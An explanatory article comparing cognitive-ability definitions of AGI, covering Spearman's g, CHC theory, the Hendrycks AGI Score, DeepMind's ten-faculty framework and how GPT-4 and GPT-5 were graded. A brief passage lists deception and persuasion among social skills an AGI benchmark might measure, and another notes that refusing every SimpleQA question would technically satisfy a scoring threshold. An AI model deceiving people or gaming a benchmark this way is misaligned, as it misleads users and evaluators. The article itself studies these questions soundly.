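# Measuring AI systems against a cognitive-ability definition of artificial general intelligence

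## What a cognitive-ability definition of AGI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system roughly as intelligent as a person across the whole range of things people use their minds for. Researchers define it in several conflicting ways. Under one family of definitions, which comes from psychology, an AI system qualifies if it matches people on every ability in a list of human mental abilities. An ability here is one kind of mental performance that can be tested, such as working memory, which is holding a few items in mind while doing something with them. From here on, AGI means a system that matches people across such a list, unless a source uses the term differently.

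A detailed definition is needed because the term "AGI" does not by itself specify a test. In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, did not think Astra was AGI either, but her reason was that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI, he answered that the word now stood for something more like a mission or a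 spirit, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu.

Longtime specialists are divided in the same way. Musser (2026) talked to several of them for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the early large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended set of tasks. Joscha Bach, who was in the field well before the current boom, thinks today's machines do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system should not have to be trained on the entire internet first. They could agree on every score Astra has obtained and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

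### The word and its definitions

Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races, but few people noticed. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. He did not require them to be conscious.

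The term used today originated separately in 2001 or 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. They were unhappy with their working title, "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel liked that it recalled the "g factor" from psychology. He also saw that "general" was an imperfect word, because no real intelligence is good at everything and generality can only be a matter of degree.

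Generality is separate from level of performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and Musser gives the first large language models as an example of systems that were general but barely articulate. A cognitive-ability definition has to specify both breadth and level, which it does through its list of abilities and its choice of people to compare with.

Two cognitive-ability definitions of AGI are detailed enough to test a system against. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. It measures ten equally weighted abilities and combines them into an AGI Score from 0 to 100%, on which GPT-5 received 57%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper with Legg among its authors, defines the milestone as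 a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. It proposes comparing a system with a sample of adults on a different set of ten abilities, which it calls faculties.

Other definitions focus on economic output or learning efficiency. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Gubrud's sentence was similar in spirit, though Burnell and colleagues obscure this by quoting it without the words "industrial or military". An economic definition describes something people will notice, but Johnson objects in Information Age that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and institutions, so a change in the labour market could alter a system's status while the system stayed the same. The standard is also strange for a single mind, because a well-educated adult does not outperform other humans at most jobs.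 Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly separate "human-level" from "economy-level" AI and decline to predict automation from their score. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns something new. As Krakauer (2026) summarises his argument in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) measures skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, so skill proves little about intelligence. Bach's complaint about devouring the internet reflects a similar concern, as does ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which Astra did well. The organisation behind it called Astra meaningful progress and declined to call it AGI. Both cognitive-ability frameworks also test learning, but as one part of a list, so a system could learn slowly from vast amounts of data and still match people on most of the list.

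### From test scores to factors

Any list of abilities needs a way to decide whether two performances reflect one ability or two. Psychologists used correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. If pupils rank in nearly the same order in French and mathematics, the correlation is near 1. If knowing a pupil's French mark doesn't help you guess their mathematics mark, it is near 0.

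In *General Intelligence*, the English psychologist Spearman (1904) compared boys at a preparatory school on four subjects, telling musical pitches apart, and musical talent. These are the correlations he observed, with one row added at the bottom.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
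| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| Loading on one common factor | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

All the correlations are positive. The lowest is between pitch and music, which is surprising because those are the two tasks that depend on the ear. Each correlates more strongly with Classics than with the other. If performance depended only on special skills, pitch and music would correlate more strongly with each other than with Classics.

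Alternatively, each score may depend partly on one thing common to all six performances and partly on something specific to that one. The common thing is called a factor, and a subject's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the factor is the only reason two subjects are correlated, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. For Classics and pitch that gives 0.96 × 0.67 = 0.64, and Spearman observed 0.66. For English and music it gives 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52, and he observed 0.51. The six loadings in the bottom row reproduce all fifteen correlations to within about 0.06, which is quite a good fit for such a simple model. The average of the squared loadings is 0.63, so the factor accounts for about 63% of the variance, or differences among the boys. Kyllonen, writing for the OECD, puts the range across the literature at 30 to 70%.

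Spearman called this common factor General Intelligence, and psychologists now write it *g*. He also found its limits in the same school, using two Latin marks, for translation and grammar, and two French marks, for prose and dictation. The Latin marks correlated 0.66 with each other, the French marks 0.71, and Latin with French 0.59 on average. If all four marks had reflected a single common factor, the last figure should have been about √(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.68. The actual figure was about 0.86 of that. Squaring 0.86 gives 74%, which left 26% of what each pair had in common specific to that language, and so due to something broader than a single test but narrower than *g*.

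Later researchers found many such groupings in the middle. In the early 1940s, Raymond Cattell began to separate fluid intelligence from crystallized intelligence. In *The Cattell-Horn-Carroll Model of Intelligence*, Russin and Condon describe fluid intelligence as using logic to solve new problems, and crystallized intelligence as mostly knowledge and abilities acquired over time. John Horn extended Cattell's scheme. In 1993, John Carroll surveyed the field's factor studies and arranged the results in three levels. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines their models. Its top level is *g*, the second level contains broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, and the third contains narrow abilities such as induction, which is finding the rule behind a set of cases.

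Hendrycks and colleagues build on the two lower levels. They call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and point out that nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests have moved toward it since the late 1990s, so tests for people already exist for much of the list. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop CHC, co-wrote the paper, so this assessment is not independent, though the paper does refer readers to the theory's critics.

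Researchers have long disagreed about what *g* is. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistic, which summarizes how test scores correlate, from *g* as a cause, a single mental capacity that makes them correlate. Only the statistic is very well established. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that scores would correlate positively without any general capacity if every test drew on a sample of many small mental processes, because the samples would overlap.

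A bigger problem for measuring AI is that factors describe differences among people and may not describe differences among machines. Krakauer applied the same kind of analysis to 19 AI models' scores on five benchmarks, in place of pupils' marks in school subjects. A single component accounted for 90% of the variance, more than *g* does in people. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which by itself raises all the correlations, and because the models learned from overlapping text. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, the figure fell from 92% to 64% with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, but the 64% comes from only four models, and Krakauer treats it as suggestive. It is still unclear whether the abilities of AI systems group as human abilities do. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that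 some human abilities will not matter in machines and that machines will have some that people lack.

A tester can infer a good deal about one of a person's abilities from the others, but the same inference is unreliable for an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. In psychology, as Krakauer stresses, "general" intelligence refers to correlations between abilities, however many there are, whereas in a cognitive-ability definition of AGI, "general" means covering all the abilities on the list.

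### Percentile, reliability and construct validity

Three more ideas from the testing of people come up all the time in this work.

A percentile is the percentage of a comparison group that a result beats. A system that outscores 620 out of 1,000 people on a reasoning test is at the 62nd percentile, and the 50th is the median, the middle of the group. The percentile depends on the group as much as on the system. Against 1,000 university graduates, the same answers might beat only 400 people. A percentile also doesn't show how far apart scores are. Where many people have nearly the same score, one extra correct answer can move a result up ten places.

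Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree. Low reliability makes related things look less related than they are. Spearman illustrated this with a man and a woman who each shot several times at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's series of hits correlated 0.74 with one another, the woman's 0.36, and his with hers only 0.52, which might suggest that they were aiming at rather different things. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) corrects for each shooter's inconsistency and gives about 1, so that inconsistency explains the whole shortfall. Measurements of AI systems are prone to the same problem because, as Burnell and colleagues warn, a system can give wildly different results when it repeats a task, especially a long one with many steps.

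Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. A test can be perfectly reliable and still lack construct validity. For example, if the story in a test of long-term memory is still in the model's input, the model will score well every time by reading the story, without having to remember it. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data, also reduces construct validity because it turns a test of reasoning into a test of recall.

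The two properties can conflict. In Spearman's corrected figures, common sense had a correlation of 0.98 with general intelligence, and mathematics 0.86. Yet he considered a boy's rank in arithmetic class a better sign of intelligence than an adult's impression of how bright the boy was, because the impression was much less accurate. Designers of AI tests face the same choice between a task close to the ability they care about, which is often hard to score consistently, and one that is easier to score consistently but less closely related to that ability.

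### The order of the work

OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In response, Johnson asked in Information Age which humans the systems would be smarter than, at what, under what conditions, and with what tools. Anyone testing a system against a cognitive-ability definition has to answer these questions, preferably in a certain order.

Evaluators first need to specify the abilities and the human standard, since every later step depends on them. They then need a scoring rule that determines whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. They can decide which tests to build only after making these choices. To support a claim that a system matches people, people must take the same tests under the same conditions.

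The evaluator must then define the system being tested. A model, meaning the trained network alone, usually runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Huxiu reports that GPT-6's scores on the same questions differed by 37 percentage points depending on the interface.

Someone also has to judge whether a system meets the definition. In September 2026, the quickest to give a verdict on Astra were the president of the company that made it and the head of one of that company's major partners. A judge with no such stake would be better, but outsiders would still need reasons to trust that judge's access, methods and independence. Scores also have to stay comparable over time. On the day of Astra's release, Brockman declared ARC-AGI-3 saturated, meaning that leading systems now score too near the top for the test to tell them apart. A saturated test has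 to be replaced with a harder one, and the evaluator then has to find a way to make this year's 60% mean the same as last year's.

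## Choosing the abilities and the human standard

The AGI Score and Google DeepMind's framework both list ten abilities, but few of them match closely. Hendrycks and colleagues took the AGI Score's abilities from CHC theory, which is based on correlations among people's test scores. Burnell and colleagues drew DeepMind's list from a wider range of research, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. The table lists the AGI Score's abilities in order, alongside any similar ones from DeepMind's list.

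| AGI Score | What it covers | Nearest entries on DeepMind's list |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | Memory |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, comprehension, composition, English usage | Perception, generation |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | Reasoning, problem solving |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, adapting to feedback, working out what others believe | Reasoning, problem solving, executive functions, social cognition |
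| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | Executive functions |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, events and procedures | Learning, memory |
| Memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently, recalling facts without inventing them | Memory, executive functions |
| Vision | Recognising, producing and reasoning about images and video | Perception, problem solving |
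| Hearing | Recognising and producing speech, rhythm, music | Perception, generation |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | None (measured separately) |
| No separate entry | | Attention, metacognition |

In DeepMind's list, executive functions keep behaviour directed at a goal, for example by planning or holding back a habitual response. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. Generation means producing text, speech or movement. Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on several of the other eight abilities.

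### What each list leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the AGI Score, spread over ten small tests such as reading speed and reaction time. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they want evaluators to record it for every ability. Their reason is a good one, since a company could raise a system's AGI Score by moving the same model to faster chips.

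Metacognition is the largest omission from the AGI Score. On DeepMind's list, it includes knowing one's limits, judging how likely an answer is to be right, and noticing errors. The closest component of the AGI Score is the 4% for not making up facts, which a system could earn through good recall even if it couldn't recognize gaps in its knowledge.

The omission probably comes from CHC. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of the theory's 16 broad abilities, which leaves out metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Factor analysis can find an ability only if people have been tested on it. DeepMind's broader list includes all four, but when Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they named those four and learning as the abilities for which good AI tests were scarcest. An evaluator starting now would therefore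 find the AGI Score much easier to use.

The AGI Score covers parts of social cognition under other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count empathy under common sense, reading facial expressions under vision, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, under reasoning. Only theory of mind has its own weight, 2%. DeepMind's list also includes social skills such as cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. Burnell and colleagues note that the last two could be harmful. Taken literally, their definition would not count a system as AGI if its honesty kept it from deceiving as well as people do, unless evaluators separated what it can do from what it is willing to do.

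DeepMind's list also includes motor control, whether of a body or of robotic parts. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors", although one of their speed tests is drawing circles quickly with a mouse pointer. CHC itself includes touch, smell and several kinds of movement. Burnell and colleagues mention touch and smell only briefly, and they allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They leave open whether a system with no body falls short on generation.

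One part of the AGI Score requires something that people can't do. It gives 3% for producing images and short videos, such as a clip of somebody typing. A well-educated adult can sketch a typist but can't produce the video without equipment, and Burnell and colleagues give direct image generation as an example of an ability that AI systems have and humans lack.

Two lists may cover the same abilities but divide them differently, which affects the result. The 16-ability version of CHC treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of the AGI Score. GPT-5 got 0 out of 10 for storage and 4 out of 10 for retrieval. Counting the two as one ability among nine would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%. Also removing speed, as DeepMind does, would raise it to 65%.

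### Which people, and how good at it

After choosing the abilities, an evaluator has to choose which people to compare the system with. Hendrycks and colleagues use a "well-educated adult", but they explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area tested, with or without a college degree. Their sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of a particular pose in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one of these. Because the standard describes an ideal person, evaluators can't recruit a sample of people who meet it.

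Burnell and colleagues propose recruiting a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want a broad sample of people whose abilities have had time to develop, which usually requires reaching adulthood and having some schooling. They then describe two levels. A system could score above the sample's median on all ten abilities, or it could reach the 99th percentile on all ten. They considered requiring a system to equal the best person in the sample, but a maximum is hard to estimate reliably because it depends on who happens to be sampled.

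Only about 9% of people would beat the median on all ten abilities if every pair of abilities correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. With a correlation of 0.5, each score is the sum of two independent, equally variable parts, one shared by all ten abilities and one specific to that ability. A person beats the median on an ability when the specific part is greater than the negative of the shared part. To do so on all ten, the negative of the shared part has to be the smallest of eleven independent numbers that all vary in the same way, and the chance of that is 1 in 11. On the same assumptions, roughly one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

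By the same calculation, if a system is only just above the median on every ability, about ten people in eleven will still be better than it at something. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on every ability matches the capabilities of at least half the sample, which is true for each ability taken alone but not necessarily for all of them together.

Three years earlier, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind had compared nine existing definitions and proposed a different standard in *Position*. Their "Levels of AGI" rate a system by how well it does on most non-physical tasks. An "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, and "Exceptional", originally called "Virtuoso", the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. In September 2023,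 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging. Nobody had yet built a Competent AGI, the level they thought best matched what most people had meant by AGI.

The word "skilled" makes this a demanding standard. For English writing, Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group changes from task to task, so a system that matched the median skilled adult on most tasks would have a wider range of skills than any individual. Later writers have sometimes dropped the word "skilled". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) equates Competent AGI with "median human-level" performance on most cognitive tasks, but the median human can't do a task at all if it requires a skill that fewer than half of adults have, such as programming.

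A hypothetical system shows how much the human standard matters. It is good at nine of the ten abilities but poor at the tenth, retaining what it learns. For simplicity, we assume that all the standards apply to the same ten abilities and that the system's answers never change.

| Standard | Nine abilities | Retaining what it learns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastery of every area, as in the AGI Score | 90% of tasks | 40% of tasks | 85%, not AGI |
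| 99th percentile of adults with upper secondary education, on all ten | 70th | 40th | Far short |
| Median of the same adults, on all ten | 70th | 40th | Short on one ability |
| Median of all adults, on all ten | 76th | 52nd | Matches people |
| Median of skilled adults, on most tasks | 55th | 30th | Competent AGI |

The fourth standard, which nobody has proposed, is the third without the education requirement. Suppose 30% of adults lack an upper secondary education, and the system outscores 80% of them and 40% of the other adults at retaining what it learns. Its percentile for that ability is then 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52, and it passes. The last verdict depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, and they decline to give a number. The invented system is a Competent AGI if the required share is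 90%, but not if it is 95%.

A percentile within a described sample is the easiest of these standards to defend, because other people can recruit a similar sample and check it. The evaluator still has to decide whether the median is high enough. That decision is about what the word AGI should mean, and the evaluator should make it before seeing any results.

### Whether the abilities hang together in machines

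The main objection to both lists is that abilities which go together in people need not do so in machines. Ilić and Gignac tested this on language models. In March 2024 they collected the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They sorted 12 tests under four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, well above the human figure. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% they consider typical of people. But the scores did not separate into the four abilities. When Ilić and Gignac fitted the CHC model, it produced negative variances, which are impossible. The only narrower grouping they could find combined knowledge with reading and writing.

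Part of the trouble may be how they labelled the tests. They counted HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, as a test of fluid reasoning. But it correlated 0.95 with Winogrande, which they had put under reading, and only 0.45 with a mathematical reasoning test they had also put under fluid reasoning. A psychologist could fairly reply that HellaSwag doesn't test fluid reasoning. The study is good evidence that CHC labels don't fit existing AI benchmarks, but weaker evidence that CHC abilities don't exist in machines.

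Other analyses disagree about whether one factor is enough. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which the correlations averaged only 0.56. The researchers who ran that analysis concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained the scores better than one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and interprets this as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

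Krakauer compiled published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half the cells in his table were empty, because early models were not tested on later benchmarks and developers stopped reporting scores on older ones. Only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks. Among these, a single component accounted for 90% of the variance. To find out how much of this came from later models being better at everything, he predicted each score from the model's release date and analysed the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The component's share fell to 77%, so progress over time had inflated the general factor but did not fully explain it.

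Krakauer also compared models released within a few months of each other, which largely avoids the problem. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to laboratories starting to specialise after all following the same approach. This explanation is plausible, but seven models in each group are too few to establish it. To check whether a second factor had appeared, he shuffled the scores 10,000 times to see how large a second component chance alone would produce. The real second component was not clearly larger than the shuffled ones in any of the seven analyses he checked this way.

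Krakauer bases his strongest claim about specialisation on the correlations between benchmarks that remain after he removes the general component. Seven of the ten turned negative, and the average across all ten was −0.24, from which he concludes that models trade off one ability against another. Most of this negative correlation follows arithmetically from removing the component. The five benchmarks count almost equally in it, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4, whatever the data.

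Among the pairs that stayed positive despite this, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and grade-school arithmetic problems correlated with writing code (0.53). This supports the objection, because both the AGI Score and CHC would put the two kinds of mathematics together. But the grouping was unstable. When Krakauer repeated the analysis within each period, the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in the first to 0.13 in the second. A list of abilities derived from machines might fit them better than CHC does, but it could be out of date within a year, and a definition of AGI needs a list that stays the same.

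Factor analysis also misses any ability on which all models score the same, because a correlation requires variation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, and if every model scores zero on an ability, it drops out of the analysis, however important it is. Neither Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests nor Krakauer's core five included long-term storage, hearing or speed, so a system can still be very uneven even if such tests show a strong general factor.

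### Criticism of CHC, and the replies

Psychologists dispute CHC as an account of people, too. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to critics including Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, who published *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* in 2019. Critics have objected that the theory explains little, makes no testable predictions and is too closely tied to one set of tests, the Woodcock-Johnson. The first objection is the most serious for AI, because CHC records which performances go together in people without explaining why. A good catalogue of these groupings may be enough for studying people, since the same ones keep turning up, but it gives no reason to expect them in a different kind of mind.

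Even a perfect theory of human abilities would leave much for AI researchers to decide. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts it in CHC's favour that psychologists developed the theory independently of any verdict about AI. But the paper points out that researchers later used their own discretion in deciding how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and certify a system, and it argues that evaluators should disclose those choices. Most readers of a headline score would never notice one such choice, the split of long-term memory into two abilities.

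One reply to these criticisms is that if nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine, giving each of them 10% avoids pretending to know. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and they call them "one of many possible configurations". But equal weights are neutral only once the list is fixed, since anyone can double the weight of an ability by splitting it in two. Equal weights also treat all the abilities as equally dispensable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for long-term storage still gets nine points from the two, though it is doubtful whether something that can't retain new information is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this, writing that a system could reach 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the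 whole cognitive profile along with the total.

A better reply from Burnell and colleagues is that their list covers what a system accomplishes, not how it does it. On this view, the abilities don't have to be related to one another in a machine. The list comes from research on people, and a system has to match people on each ability, however it is organised internally. Morris and colleagues had adopted the same principle in 2023.

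This saves the definition but makes testing harder. Psychologists can measure short-term memory by asking people to repeat a string of digits, because people who do this well tend to do well at similar tasks. A machine's result may show only how well it repeats digits, so evaluators need many more tasks for each ability. Morris and colleagues warned that tests from psychology may lack construct validity for computers and that researchers need to check them first.

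The two frameworks also differ over how far to take the principle. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying ability, and they distrust workarounds, or "capability contortions", such as rereading an enormous input because the model cannot store anything new. Burnell and colleagues see the division between short-term and long-term memory as a feature of human brains, and would measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time. A system that saved everything to a file and consulted it reliably might do well on DeepMind's memory tests and still be judged unable to form new memories under the AGI Score.

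Burnell and colleagues support their list of ten abilities by hypothesizing that a system with a significant weakness in any one of them will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. This hypothesis does not depend on correlations among people. Researchers could test it by checking, for instance, whether systems that do badly on planning tests also do worse at long, many-step jobs than their other results would predict. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that such work is still needed. If a weakness in some ability never led to failure at anything people do, there would be little reason to keep that ability on the list, however well established it is in human psychology.

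## Scoring a system ability by ability

The AGI Score is out of 100 points, with ten points for each of its ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a few dozen tasks, give sample questions, and for many tasks name an existing benchmark and the result a system needs, but they don't provide a fixed set of questions. A grader works through the tasks with the best tests available at the time and adds up the points. Because the tests can change, scores from different years are harder to compare.

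Much of the scoring is manual. The grader might play the opening of "White Christmas" and ask for the next word, or show the system all of *Wicked* and ask who took credit for levitating Nessarose. Two graders can reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this because readers can judge for themselves whether each grader's decisions are reasonable.

### How a grader awards points

Each ability has several components, most of them worth between one and four points. These are some of the requirements.

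| Component | Points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 2 | Over 85% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and over 80% on a test of everyday moral judgment |
| Science | 2 | A mark of 5 on Advanced Placement exams: one point for one subject, two for two |
| Algebra | 2 | One point for school-level problems, two for competition level; over 90% on the algebra part of the MATH benchmark earns both |
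| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions |
| Induction | 4 | Percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices: up to two points in words, two in pictures |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test |
| Avoiding made-up facts | 4 | Under 5% made-up answers on SimpleQA, without internet search |
| Visual perception | 4 | Two points for any one of five tasks, four for all five |
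| Visual reasoning | 2 | Over 80% on each of five benchmarks |
| Speech recognition | 4 | Two points for clean recordings, two more for noisy ones, with no more errors than people make |

Advanced Placement exams test American high-school students on university-level material and are scored from 1 to 5. Full marks for science require proficiency in two of physics, chemistry and biology, so a system that knew no chemistry could still get them. History requires two subjects out of four, and social science two out of five. Hendrycks and colleagues chose these rules to test for the appreciable knowledge that an educated adult has, rather than knowledge of every subject.

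Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which each puzzle is a grid of patterns with one missing. The test-taker has to find the rule and pick the pattern that completes the grid. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles, each in two versions, one in pictures and one in words. For each version, the grader averages the system's percentiles among people on the two sets. An average below the 50th percentile earns no points, the 50th up to the 90th earns one, and the 90th or above earns two. A system that reaches the 94th and 88th percentiles in words and the 52nd and 44th in pictures averages 91 and 48, so it earns two points for words and none for pictures. Raising its picture average to 50 would earn one more point, but raising it further would earn nothing extra until it reached 90.

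Most of the other components also have steps like this. A system that can do one of the five visual perception tasks gets the same two points as a system that can do four. Steps make grading simple and keep graders from awarding points for trivial progress, but they also hide a lot of real progress.

The requirements are also based on different groups of people. A 5 on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who took that exam. The top mark on Raven's matrices means the 90th percentile of a human population. Hendrycks and colleagues simply call 86% on LogiQA 2.0 "human-level", and on the speed tests a system only has to match the average well-educated adult. So a total of 100%, which means that a system has passed everything, doesn't correspond to any single human percentile.

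### Necessary tests and sufficient tests

For some components, the benchmark in the table is sufficient, which means a system that passes it earns the points if it also passes checks for memorisation and robustness. LogiQA 2.0, the Advanced Placement exams and the card-sorting test are sufficient. A system that fails a sufficient test may still earn the points by showing the ability in another way.

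Passing other benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient to earn the points. For example, theory of mind has two such benchmarks, FANToM and ToMBench, with human-level results of 87.5% and 85.4%. A system that scores 95% on FANToM and 80% on ToMBench gets neither of the two points. If it scores 90% on both, the grader still has to try other questions of the same kind. In one sample question, Mary buys a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

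Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient, because an automatic benchmark rarely covers the whole task it is supposed to test. SimpleQA, for example, consists of very specific factual questions. A system that refused to answer any of them would make nothing up and so meet the 5% requirement. Because passing the benchmark is not sufficient, a grader could still withhold the four points.

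Some criteria are worded more loosely. A score above 85% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, "strongly suggests" that a system can understand single sentences. Other components, including popular culture, musical judgment and natural-sounding speech, have no numerical requirement. For these, the grader has only the sample questions as a guide, so a second grader can check the first one's decisions only if the first has published the questions and answers.

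To check whether contamination has let a system memorise answers, the grader rewords the questions, or writes similar ones with different answers, and sees whether the system still does well. If a system got 88% on the original LogiQA questions and 87% on reworded ones, it would keep its two points. If it got 88% and then 64%, it had probably seen the originals in training, and the grader should not count the 88%. Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify how large a drop is too large. A careful grader would set a limit before testing, because a drop of eight percentage points is easier to excuse once the grader knows the system needs those two points to reach a round number.

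### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The last column lists the components on which GPT-5 lost points.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture (1 of 2) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction (2 of 4), adaptation (0 of 1) |
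| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sound (0 of 2), images (1 of 4), combining senses (1 of 2) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Avoiding made-up facts (0 of 4), fluency (4 of 6) |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Perception (2 of 4), generation (2 of 3), reasoning (0 of 2), scanning (0 of 1) |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm and music (0 of 3), voice (2 of 3) |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | All but reading, writing and arithmetic (0 of 7) |
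| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the version tested could not take in images or sound. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing.

Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. To score any points, a system has to learn something new, such as a story, a list or a procedure, and use it in a separate session after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Neither model could do this, because their networks don't change after training and so don't store anything users tell them. Soon after the paper appeared, Khoja, one of its co-authors, reviewed GPT-5's failures with Hiscott in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They expected ordinary research and engineering to fix almost all of them, and thought only long-term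 memory storage would need a breakthrough, about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

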